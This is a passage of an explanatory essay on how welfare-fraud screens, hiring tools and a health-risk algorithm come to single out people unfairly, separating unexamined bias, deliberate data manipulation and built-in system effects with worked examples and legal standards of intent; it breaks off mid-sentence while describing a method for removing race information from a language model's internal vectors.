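# Unexamined bias, deliberate manipulation and built-in error in AI systems that single out people

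## How a trained system comes to single out people

Public bodies and companies use artificial intelligence to sort people. An employer's software ranks job applicants. A benefits office flags claims for staff to check, police commanders send patrols where a program forecasts crime, and armed forces, according to press reports, have used AI to pick out people to attack. A system can also single people out by serving them worse than others, as when a speech recogniser fails on one accent. In each case, someone applies a pattern drawn from many people's records to a particular person, who may not fit it.

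Most such systems are built with machine learning. Programmers supply past cases with known outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the system until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. The trainer, meaning the person, company or state body that chooses the data, the outcomes and any later adjustments, therefore shapes the result without writing a rule for, say, spotting a fraudster. A screen for welfare fraud in the Dutch city of Rotterdam shows these choices unusually well, because the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained nearly all of its parts. The city handed over the code and the trained model. It refused to release the training data but later sent charts whose source code contained the data.

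### From records to a flag

Rotterdam first chose a population to screen, which was the roughly 30,000 residents living on welfare. Other authorities chose differently. Amsterdam screened new applications for welfare, and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) screens requests for an advance on a first payment of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. A system can't flag anyone outside the chosen population, even if they are dishonest.

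Next, Rotterdam's model took in records with 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, marital status, skill in Dutch and caseworkers' opinions, even on physical appearance. Such records reflect the habits of the office that kept them. One field gave the language a person spoke, with codes for 265 languages, but many people had a 0, which Rotterdam admitted it did not understand. The model used the field anyway, and people with a 0 were overrepresented among the high scorers.

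To learn from past cases, a system needs a label for each one, which is the recorded answer it learns to predict. Rotterdam took its labels, "fraud" or "no fraud", from earlier investigations. Investigators had picked some of those people at random, some after anonymous tips, some in sweeps of a particular group, and in later years some because the model itself had flagged them. The "fraud" label was also misleading, because it covered unintended breaches of the rules as well as deliberate ones. The model therefore learned to predict whether an investigation would end in a finding, and a person who forgot to report a change in income counted the same as someone who broke the rules on purpose. Amsterdam's model instead predicted whether an application was "investigation worthy", and Lighthouse Reports found that the city had admitted its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Both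 cities used proxy labels, which stand in for what the city wanted to know.

Rotterdam's training method builds decision trees. A tree is a chain of up to nine questions about a person, such as whether the person is a woman. Each answer leads to the next question, and the chain ends in a number. The method builds one tree, measures how far its numbers are from the labels, builds a second tree to correct the errors, and continues until there are 500 trees. To score a person, the program adds up the numbers from all the trees and rescales the total to a risk score between 0 and 1. Age came out as the most important input, nearly three times as important as the next, because splitting people by age helped to reproduce the labels. Nobody had to decide that age should matter. It is doubtful that the pattern held across the whole city, because a representative training set of that size would have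 included about 880 people under 27, and Rotterdam's had 52.

The system flags a person when their score is above a threshold that someone has set. Rotterdam ranked its recipients and referred the top tenth for investigation. (Lighthouse Reports also puts the yearly average at about 1,000 people, which is well short of a tenth of 30,000.) Amsterdam used a fixed threshold of 0.56. An office with a quota knows in advance how many people it will investigate. If it uses a fixed threshold instead, the number depends on how many people score above it, and the office can end up investigating far more people than it meant to.

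Staff then act on the flag. In Rotterdam, some people had to send in bank statements or proof of address. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly counted toothbrushes and sifted through laundry. Small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands or the loss of the benefit.

Authorities usually stress that a person makes the decision. *Researchworthiness*, an entry by the Municipality of Amsterdam in the Dutch public register of algorithms, describes a procedure in which one employee checks whether a flagged application is worth investigating, a second investigates it and a third decides. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published in the British register in December 2025, describes a different precaution. The employee who reviews a request sees no risk score, does not know that the model sent it, and receives control cases mixed in with the flagged ones.

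*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, a distinction that helps in reading official assurances. In October 2026 a member of parliament asked DWP how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and with what results for different groups. The department gave no such figures. It replied that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That is compatible with using a model to pick out requests for an employee to examine, as the Advances model does. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model to choose which Universal Credit claims to review, again with staff making all the decisions. A careful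 human decision at the end can prevent a wrongful refusal, but an honest claimant whom investigators clear has still gone through the investigation.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is a person whom the system flags but who lacks the trait it is meant to find. How serious false positives are depends on what they are compared with, and there are several standard comparisons. The base rate is the share of a group that has the trait. Recall is the share of people with the trait whom the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the trait. The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom the system flags.

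Lighthouse Reports published such figures for Amsterdam's first model, broken down by nationality. The numbers below convert its percentages to counts per 1,000 applicants in each group, with small differences from rounding.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating (base rate) | 470 | 597 |
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Flagged rightly | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
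| Precision | 60% | 67% |
| Recall | 44% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 44% |

Flags on Dutch applicants were wrong 40 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for non-Dutch applicants. But the same model, on the same data, was much more likely to flag a non-Dutch applicant whose papers were in order than a Dutch applicant in the same position. Investigators handling flagged files have reason to care about the first comparison, which concerns precision, while honest applicants have reason to care about the second, which concerns the false positive rate.

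Such figures depend heavily on base rates. About half of the cases in the table were worth investigating, whereas Amsterdam's caseworkers, before the model, had flagged only about 7 percent of the people they dealt with. Suppose 7 percent was the true share, and the model kept the recall and false positive rate it had for Dutch applicants. Out of 1,000 people, it would flag 31 of the 70 who were worth investigating and 240 of the 930 who were not. Precision would fall from 60 percent to about 11 percent, even though the model had not changed.

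Rotterdam could estimate its base rate because it chose some people for investigation at random, and about 21 percent of them had broken a rule in some way. The city's evaluation found the model 50 percent more accurate than random selection. If that means flagged people had broken a rule one and a half times as often as people drawn at random, precision was a little over 31 percent, and more than two-thirds of the investigations the model prompted found nothing. The journalists showed Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist, a graph of the model's recall against its false positive rate, and she called it "essentially random guessing".

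The base rate of fraud among requests for the British advances is uncertain. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to the chair of that parliamentary committee, Peter Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, wrote that DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests. Over three years, staff had refused about 7,000 requests that the model flagged, in a scheme that paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. DWP describes the model as around three times more effective than a random control sample. That is an improvement, but the share of flags that are wrong still depends on the base rate. If 1 percent of requests are fraudulent, a threefold improvement would leave 97 of every 100 flags wrong, whereas at 20 percent it would leave 40 wrong.

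### Three meanings of "bias"

People who disagree about whether a system is biased often mean different things by the word. To a statistician, bias is error that leans in one direction. Around half of Rotterdam's training cases carried the fraud label, compared with 21 percent in the random checks, so a model that learned from them would tend to overestimate everyone's risk. This bias need not hurt one group more than another. In a city that selects the highest-scoring tenth, it need not hurt anyone, because the ranking stays the same if all the scores rise together. More than half of Amsterdam's training cases also carried the label, but the city used a fixed score as its threshold, so inflated scores would put more people above it. In a 2023 pilot, the number of investigations rose, although the model was meant to reduce it, and Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was probably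 too low.

In public argument, bias more often means unequal results between groups. DWP's own fairness review, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and that the referrals were correct about equally often for both. Because about the same share of referrals was wrong in each group, non-UK nationals also had more than twice as many wrongful referrals per thousand requests.

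The result was worse for claimants aged 55 to 65, whom the model referred 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44. Their referrals were correct only 0.58 times as often. This unequal result seems to come with statistical bias, since the model's scores for older claimants were too high relative to those for younger ones. DWP decided to retrain the model and keep it running, with "minimal concerns" about discrimination. All of these comparisons are weakened by counting a referral as "correct" if an employee refused the advance, because a prejudice shared by staff and the model would then count as accuracy.

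Bias can also mean wrongful treatment, which is a moral or legal judgement that cannot be made from a table of rates alone. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people as high-risk by their language is indirect discrimination on grounds of origin. On that view, Rotterdam should not have scored people on their Dutch, even if poor Dutch had predicted breaches well. The city later acknowledged that its language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background.

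The British dispute shows how easily one sense can be confused with another. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into the Advances model and closed the matter in August 2026. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that classified material from DWP had satisfied the authority that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". That answer addresses treatment, or one form of it, but does not explain the figure of 2.27, because other inputs can vary with nationality and produce a gap even if the model does not use nationality. None of the 15 inputs to Amsterdam's first model stated an applicant's gender or racial background, yet the model flagged 53 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 35 percent of Dutch ones.

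### What changes with a large language model

Unlike a fraud screen, which checks one population for fraud, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) will answer almost any question about anyone. Its developers train it in several stages.

In pretraining, developers collect an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and train the model to predict each fragment of a text from the fragments before it. The next fragment serves as the label, so nobody has to label the text by hand. The model learns grammar and many facts this way, but it also learns how people on the web write about women, nurses, Muslims or the unemployed. Nobody chose those associations one by one, and there is too much text for anyone to have read more than a small fraction of it.

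Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on far fewer and much more deliberately chosen examples. Typically, people write good answers for the model to imitate or mark which of two answers is better, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. Whoever writes the instructions for the people marking answers has a large say in how the model handles a contested subject or a particular group of people.

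The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the model receives before each conversation, usually hidden from the user. The company running the service can rewrite it in minutes, without retraining the model, and the model's behaviour changes with the next conversation. An investigator who examines only the training data will miss these instructions.

Developers also sell or give away large general models, called foundation models, for others to build on. A recruitment firm might take one, fine-tune it on its own hiring records, add a system prompt that asks for a shortlist, and sell the product to employers. The product still has every step of the Rotterdam screen, but the steps are scattered. The pretraining labels came from the web, the fine-tuning labels came from past recruiters, and the threshold may be just the words "the best ten" in a prompt. The employer who turns down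 the eleventh applicant may not know any of this. If the foundation model is biased, many firms' products can inherit that bias.

Errors are also harder to count with a language model. Rotterdam could check a flag against the result of an investigation, but nobody records a right answer for most of what people ask a model. If its advice gets worse when a user writes in dialect or mentions a foreign nationality, those users will hardly notice, since each sees only their own answers.

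The cause of the harm a system does to the people it singles out can remain unclear even with figures on whom it flags. When Lighthouse Reports gave everyone in Rotterdam's data the profile of a migrant mother, the model was more than five times as likely to flag them as when they had the profile of a single Dutch man. Past investigations may have focused disproportionately on such women, without anyone checking for this bias. Someone may have wanted the model to flag them more often. Or the disparity may come from prediction itself and persist even with perfectly accurate data.

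## Three causes of the same harm, and how they differ

Each of the three suspicions about Rotterdam's scores involves a different cause, and telling these causes apart requires knowing what counts as each one.

Unexamined bias is a skew inherited from data that the trainer didn't intend and could have checked for but didn't. The definition excludes skews the trainer wanted and skews the trainer had no means of finding.

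Deliberate manipulation is a change to data, labels or training meant to skew how a system treats some people or subjects. Because the definition depends on purpose, it includes a failed attempt that doesn't change whom the system flags, but excludes an accidental editing error, even one that seriously harms a thousand people.

A harmful pattern is a system effect if it comes from prediction, learning or deployment itself and would remain even if the data were accurate and nobody meant harm.

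### Two districts, three pasts

Suppose a benefits office screens two districts, A and B, with 10,000 claimants each, and has the staff for 2,000 investigations. It uses a crude system that estimates each district's fraud rate from past cases and divides the flags in proportion to those rates. If the estimated rates are *a* and *b*, district B gets 2,000 × *b* / (*a* + *b*) flags. Within each district, the system picks people at random. This year it flags 500 people in A and 1,500 in B. At least three different histories could have produced this split.

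In one case, the office checks everyone in a fair sample of 1,000 claimants from each of districts A and B. It finds 50 frauds in each district and clears the other 950 claimants. The trainer, who wants B investigated more, then deletes 667 of B's 950 cleared cases. Fraud now makes up 50 of B's 333 remaining records, or 15 percent, against 5 percent in A. Every remaining record is true, so an auditor who compared them with the paper files would find no mistake.

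In another version of the example, nobody deletes anything. The true fraud rate is 5 percent in both districts, or about 500 people in each. Over the years inspectors checked 2,000 people in A and 6,000 in B, perhaps because their office was in B. They found 100 frauds in A and 300 in B, again 5 percent of those they checked. But the office recorded everyone they had never visited as clean. The trainer uses the file unchanged, and the system learns a rate of 1 percent for A and 3 percent for B. Here the records themselves are wrong, because they list 400 undetected frauds in A and 200 in B as honest claimants.

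| | Deleted cases: A | Deleted cases: B | Uneven checks: A | Uneven checks: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People checked | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Frauds found | 50 | 50 | 100 | 300 |
| Records the system learns from | 1,000 | 333 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraud rate learned | 5% | 15% | 1% | 3% |
| Flags | 500 | 1,500 | 500 | 1,500 |

Both systems do the same harm. Each flags 1,425 of the 9,500 honest claimants in district B (15 percent) and 475 of the 9,500 in district A (5 percent). Precision is 5 percent in both districts, because each system picks at random within a district and the two districts are equally honest. An auditor who compared only precision would therefore pass both systems.

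In the third case, the records are accurate and fraud really is more common in B. The system flags people in the same pattern as before, and an honest person in B is still more likely to be investigated than an honest person in A, even though nobody has tampered with or overlooked anything.

If the records had been accurate, rather than trimmed or based on uneven checks, the system would have learned a fraud rate of 5 percent for both districts and flagged 1,000 people in each. Neither case therefore involves a system effect. The deletion is manipulation because of what the trainer wanted. The uneven checks are unexamined bias, provided the trainer could have discovered them. With a list of visits, the trainer could easily have done so by dividing B's 300 frauds by the 6,000 people checked instead of by all 10,000 claimants, which gives 5 percent. Without a list, the office could still have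 checked some people at random, as Rotterdam did.

If the office does neither, the error can sustain itself. This year's 1,500 investigations in B will find about 75 frauds, and the 500 in A about 25. If the office trains its next system on those results and again counts everyone else as clean, the three-to-one ratio will seem confirmed. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) describes the same loop among factory workers. Managers who watch one site more closely record more mistakes there, and the higher count then seems to justify watching it even more closely.

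### Where the skew entered, and what the trainer knew

Small changes to these stories can change which definition applies, or produce a case that fits none of them or more than one. Suppose an archiving program purged the 667 cleared cases from B's computer because the files were old. The data and the flags are the same as after the deliberate deletion, but the cause is now unexamined bias. Or suppose the trainer notices that inspectors favoured B, is pleased, and uses the file for that reason. The trainer has altered nothing, so "manipulation" is a doubtful label, but "unexamined" is clearly wrong. If the inspectors kept no list and the office had no way to run random checks, the skew is inherited and none of the three names fits. A trainer with accurate records might also feed the system each claimant's district solely to have B investigated more. That is a system effect, because a well-meaning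 trainer who used the same input would get the same pattern, but this trainer also caused it on purpose.

The list of three causes does not work in these cases because it combines where the skew entered with what the trainer wanted or knew. Skew can enter through the records, or through prediction, learning or deployment. "System effect" describes where the skew entered, "deliberate manipulation" mainly describes what the trainer wanted or knew, and "unexamined bias" describes some of both.

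The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, distinguishes four states of mind. People act purposely if they consciously aim for a result, and knowingly if they are practically certain it will follow. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if they should be aware of such a risk but are not. For both recklessness and negligence, the lapse must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave.

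The US Supreme Court defined wilful ignorance, which it calls wilful blindness, in Global-Tech v. SEB, a 2011 patent ruling reproduced on FindLaw. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. In that case, a Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a French company's deep fryer from a model sold abroad, which carried no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to search for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. He found nothing and said so in writing. The justices rejected the lower court's test of "deliberate indifference" to a known risk because it required no active effort to avoid knowing. A company that commissions a bias audit but withholds the key file from the auditor would be acting much as the manufacturer did.

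Other writers define willful ignorance more loosely. Simons (2022) starts with mere suspicion that the incriminating fact exists, and lists "deliberate indifference" as another name for the doctrine, although the Court found that standard inadequate. *A framework for blaming willful ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) defines it as the deliberate avoidance of knowledge, and notes that a high cost of finding out gives people another reason to stay ignorant. This matters for AI because checks cost money and trainers skip many of them for mundane reasons. It seems best to reserve the term for a trainer who avoids a check because of what it would probably show.

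The table crosses the two questions, using the two districts for examples.

| What the trainer wanted or knew | The skew is in the records | The skew comes from prediction, learning or deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Intention:** wants the skew | Deletes B's cleared cases | Has accurate records, and adds district as an input so that B gets more flags |
| **Recklessness:** knows of a serious, unjustified risk of skew and goes ahead | Hears that inspectors favoured B, and trains on the file anyway | Hears that honest people in B may get more flags, and launches anyway |
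| **Wilful ignorance:** suspects a skew and avoids the check for that reason | Asks the office to leave out the list of visits | Cancels a planned count of errors by district |
| **Negligence:** misses a risk that a careful trainer would have seen | Never asks how inspectors chose whom to visit | Never thinks of counting errors by district |
| **Blameless ignorance:** does not know, and no reasonable check would have shown it | Gets a file with no list of visits, and has no way to run new checks | Tests with care, but the skew appears only after an unforeseeable change in B |

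Manipulation takes up the top row. Unexamined bias covers the middle three rows of the records column, a range wide enough to include both a trainer who asks for the list of visits to be kept out of the file and a trainer who never thought about visits. The right column holds the system effects. Someone can foresee a system effect, or even want it, so describing a harm as "built in" does not establish what the trainer knew.

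The table has no row for a trainer who is certain that B will get too many flags and doesn't want that, but launches anyway to meet a Friday deadline. Under the *Model Penal Code*, this trainer would be acting knowingly, and knowledge is enough wherever a law requires recklessness. The recklessness row is therefore the nearest fit, though it understates the trainer's fault.

Several people also often share the work of a trainer. An engineer may have deleted the files, a manager may never have asked why B's sample was so small, and the company that employs them both may have told its client that it had tested the system. The same skew then belongs in several rows, depending on whose state of mind one considers.

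Legal writing on AI sometimes overlooks these differences. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that the people who create models may miss evidence of systemic bias in data or make mistakes, and calls these errors of omission "innocent by nature". Some are, but a trainer can also leave out a check wilfully or negligently, and the omission alone does not show which of the three occurred.

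### Older ways of sorting bias

Scholars had classified the sources of bias long before benefits offices used machine learning. The best-known early scheme, from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), has three categories.

Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that are older than the system. One example is a program written to apply the British Nationality Act of 1981. The Act treated a woman as the mother of all her children but a man as the father only of his legitimate ones, and the program applied that rule as written. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from design decisions. If a database for matching organ donors with patients spreads the candidates over several screens, doctors may favour whoever appears on the first. Emergent bias appears only once a system is in use, for instance when the people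 it serves are no longer the people its designers had in mind.

The inspectors' habit of visiting B is a clear case of preexisting bias. The trainer who deletes B's cleared cases out of hostility also falls into this category, because Friedman and Nissenbaum include the personal attitudes of designers and clients. They point out that preexisting bias can enter a system through conscious effort or without anyone noticing. But they don't classify bias by intention, so the category includes both cases even though they differ in almost every way that would matter to a court. They divide system effects between technical and emergent bias.

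Suresh and Guttag sort by stage instead. Their seven sources follow a system from the world it draws on to the people who use it:

- Historical bias: the world itself is such that even perfectly measured data lead to harm.
- Representation bias: the sample contains too little of some group.
- Measurement bias: the recorded inputs or labels are poor stand-ins for the real thing, or offices record them differently for different groups.
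- Aggregation bias: one model serves groups that need different ones.
- Learning bias: choices in training, such as what to optimise, widen the gaps between groups.
- Evaluation bias: developers test on data unlike the people the system will meet.
- Deployment bias: people use the system for something other than its intended task.

This scheme helps in choosing a repair. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women. She adds more women's records and the model improves. A colleague whose model underrates women as lab technicians also adds more women's records, but his model doesn't improve because his labels are ratings by people who underrated women.

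They also write the process as a chain of functions, which makes the difference precise. A function *s* selects which cases enter the sample, and a function *t* turns the truth about each case into a recorded label. In the example of the two districts, the deletion is a fault in *s*. The uneven checks are a fault in *t*, which turns a true fraud rate of 5 percent into recorded rates of 1 percent in A and 3 percent in B. A new, fair sample from B therefore repairs the trimmed file. But adding more records made under the old rule, which marks every unvisited person clean, would not change the ratio between the districts.

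None of the seven sources covers tampering. The deletion comes closest to representation bias, since the file now holds too few of B's honest claimants, but the same *s* also describes the archiving program that purged the same 667 files by accident. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), an earlier version of the scheme with six sources, set intention aside by using "bias" to mean "an unintended or potentially harmful property of the data". The later version dropped "unintended" from the title but didn't add a place for harm that somebody wants. This omission matters even for repair. A remedy aimed at the right stage works only if the people who apply it want it to, since a hostile trainer who receives a fresh sample can trim that one too.

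One reason for the gap may be that researchers thought intended harm was rare. Barocas and Selbst write in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that algorithmic discrimination is "almost always" unintentional. If they are right, a scheme that ignores purpose will misdescribe few cases. But it will still miss many differences among unintentional harms, which fill every row of the table except the top one and range from the trainer who was warned and went ahead to the trainer who could not have known.

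### The objection that data are never neutral

All of this assumes that we can separate a skew somebody put into the data from one that was already there. Many scholars would say that all data is skewed. Barocas and Selbst wrote in a 2015 draft of their article, "Big data claims to be neutral. It isn't." Katyal also rejects the idea that algorithms are objective and neutral, and Suresh and Guttag complain that talk of "biased data" treats data as separate from the process that produced it.

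The example of the two districts supports this view. People decided where to send inspectors, to count unvisited claimants as clean, and what to call fraud. Each of these choices shaped the rates the system learned, just as the deletion did, so we need a reason to call the deletion manipulation and the other choices inheritance.

Manipulation, as defined above, depends on a person's purpose and doesn't require neutral data to depart from. One test is whether the person would have made the same choice if it had left B's rate unchanged. The trainer who deleted 667 cases would have had no reason to do so. The clerk who marked unvisited people as clean probably would have done it anyway, since the form needed an entry. If the inspectors went to B because they disliked the people there, they created the skew on purpose and the trainer adopted it without noticing, which is inherited manipulation.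 Motives can be mixed, and some cases will be hard to classify, but the deletion is still a clear case of manipulation.

The objection is stronger against the word "accurate" in the definition of a system effect. Rotterdam's "fraud" label, which also covered honest mistakes, may have been an accurate record of who had broken a rule, but not of who had been dishonest. Suppose people who read Dutch poorly made more of these mistakes. The extra flags on them would be a system effect if the label was meant to capture rule-breaking, but unexamined bias if it was meant to capture dishonesty. Identifying the cause therefore requires knowing what the label is supposed to measure.

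A system may be accurate by an agreed measure and still do harm. Suresh and Guttag note that in 2018 women headed 5 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An image search for "CEO" in which 5 percent of the pictures showed women would have been accurate, but it might have reinforced the idea that the job is for men. Any such harm would be a system effect by the definition above, because it would occur even with perfect records, although its roots lie in generations of decisions about whom to promote. Google changed its results to show more women. This meets the definition of deliberate manipulation, because Google deliberately changed how its system presents a group of people, and the new results were skewed relative to the real share of female chief executives. Many people would nonetheless approve of the change. The term describes only what someone intended,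 so whether the act was wrong needs a separate argument.

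## Bias inherited from data nobody checked

People who train a model can pass on a bias they neither created nor wanted by using records that others made for other purposes. Checks can expose the most common kinds of bias, but trainers often skip them. Rotterdam never ran code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025), and the French social security agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

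### From the world into the model

Accurate records can be biased if they record unfair decisions. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers sent more than 83,000 made-up applications to American employers. Distinctively Black names lowered the employers' contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. A model trained to predict whom those employers contact would learn this difference, and an auditor checking the records for false entries would find none.

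Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, the best-known example, learned from about ten years of applications, most of them from men, and marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Engineers removed that effect but could not rule out others, and Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had dropped the tool. Comparing the results for pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex or race can reveal such bias without access to the training data.

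Language models pick up similar patterns from web text. One test represents words as lists of numbers and measures, for instance, whether men's names are closer than women's names to words about careers. The review *Bias in AI systems* reports that such tests repeatedly find similar associations for both gender and race.

A group that hardly appears in the training data has little influence on what a model learns. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru could not see the companies' training photographs, so they could not establish the cause. But they found that two standard collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, which would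 have made the failures easy to miss. If darker-skinned women make up 5 percent of a test set, error rates of 35 percent for them and 1 percent for everyone else average out to only 2.7 percent. Counting who is in the data, and then the errors for each group, can reveal such failures.

When people supply the labels, the model learns to predict their opinions. Amsterdam's caseworkers had labelled past applications as "investigation worthy" or not, and Lighthouse Reports points out that they may have wrongly given non-Dutch people that label more often. A trainer can test for this by giving several caseworkers the same file under different names. If the label changes with the name, the caseworkers are prejudiced, and if it changes with the caseworker, the criterion is too vague. Opinions can also enter through the inputs. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) describes how claimants in Rotterdam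 fared worse if they seemed shy to their social worker.

Records also go out of date. Suppose a benefits office used to require self-employed claimants to report their income every month, and many missed a deadline. The office then switches to yearly reports, and most of these breaches disappear. A model trained on the old files will keep flagging self-employed cleaners and delivery riders for investigation over a fault that few of them can still commit, although every label was correct when entered. The trainer could have checked for this by holding back the latest year's cases, training the model on the earlier ones, and looking for groups on whom it had become less accurate.

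Developers recognise many of these dangers. De Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola (2026), in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development*, collected accounts from 25 professionals on four AI projects at a software company based in Brazil. The professionals described warning signs that included unbalanced datasets, inadequate metrics and ad hoc testing. The study covers only one company, chosen for convenience, so it can't show how widespread such knowledge is, but its findings make it harder to excuse every missed skew as unforeseeable.

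### When cost stood for illness

Proxy labels are especially easy to miss, because a model can predict its label well for everyone and still fail at the task it was meant to do. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had the data to trace one such failure to its source.

American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. The tool in the study used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year, and health systems treated this prediction as a forecast of medical need. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration by the programme, and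 doctors were prompted to consider anyone above the 55th.

The researchers obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and linked them to the patients' health records and actual costs. For a risk score R and an outcome Y, they asked whether

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

that is, whether Black and White patients with the same score had the same outcome on average.

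Black and White patients with the same score had roughly the same costs. At the median score, costs in the following year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were clearly sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

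Both results are possible because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, it spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle with transport or time off work, that many Black patients distrust the health system, and that some doctors treat Black patients differently. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicted costs accurately was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

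To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, leaving out race and changing only the label. The table describes the 3 percent of patients whom each model scored highest.

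| Label the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, to 26.7 percent. That group accounted for less of the total spending, however, which matters to a hospital whose main aim is to save money. The 26.7 percent figure is a better guide to what a new label can achieve than the 46.5 percent from the simulation, which relied on knowing how ill everyone turned out to be.

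Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9 percent.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

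The manufacturer could evidently have run this check earlier, since it already had the data, and researchers had known about the gap in spending for at least two decades. In the manufacturer's defence, the programmes do aim partly to reduce costs, and its choice of label was standard. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used tools, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. But testing a model against its own label can't reveal that the label is the wrong one. That requires comparing the scores, group by group, with a separate measure of what the system is supposed to find.

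### Why deleting race or sex is not enough

The software in the hospital study was biased even though it had no information about race. Other inputs can stand in for a deleted attribute, and a short formula shows how much of its influence they preserve. Let g stand for a person's group and X for everything left in the file. The best prediction of an outcome Y from X alone is

E[Y | X] = Σ P(g | X) × E[Y | X, g],

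where the sum runs over the groups. This is an average of the predictions for each group, weighted by how likely a person with file X is to belong to it. If X makes the group nearly certain, deleting g changes almost nothing.

The wording of a CV can reveal the applicant's gender. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers had six language models generate 35,280 CVs across 98 occupations, with gender assigned at random. Even after all direct references to gender were removed, a classifier identified the assigned gender with 81 percent accuracy.

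Suppose past recruiters invited 30 percent of men and 20 percent of equally qualified women, that men and women applied in equal numbers, and that a CV's wording correctly indicates the applicant's sex 81 percent of the time. The model will predict an invitation rate of 0.81 × 30 + 0.19 × 20 = 28.1 percent for a CV that reads like a man's, and 21.9 percent for one that reads like a woman's. Because some men write like women and some women write like men, the average prediction is 26.9 percent for men and 23.1 percent for women. Deleting the column for sex therefore reduces the gap from 10 points to 3.8. If other clues raised the accuracy to 95 percent, the gap would be 8.1 points. Language models wrote the CVs in the experiment, and CVs that people write themselves may reveal more or less about their sex.

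An applicant's college can reveal race in the same way. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added alumni network memberships to anonymised CVs. Some networks were at Howard or Morehouse, historically Black institutions, and others were at Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. The language models favoured applicants from the Black institutions. These colleges differ in more than race, but the gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race.

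They did this with a more thorough kind of deletion. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, or vector, v. Karvonen and Marks averaged these vectors over texts about Black people and over texts about White people, and took the direction u from one average to the other. Then they moved every vector along u to the midpoint b between the two groups:

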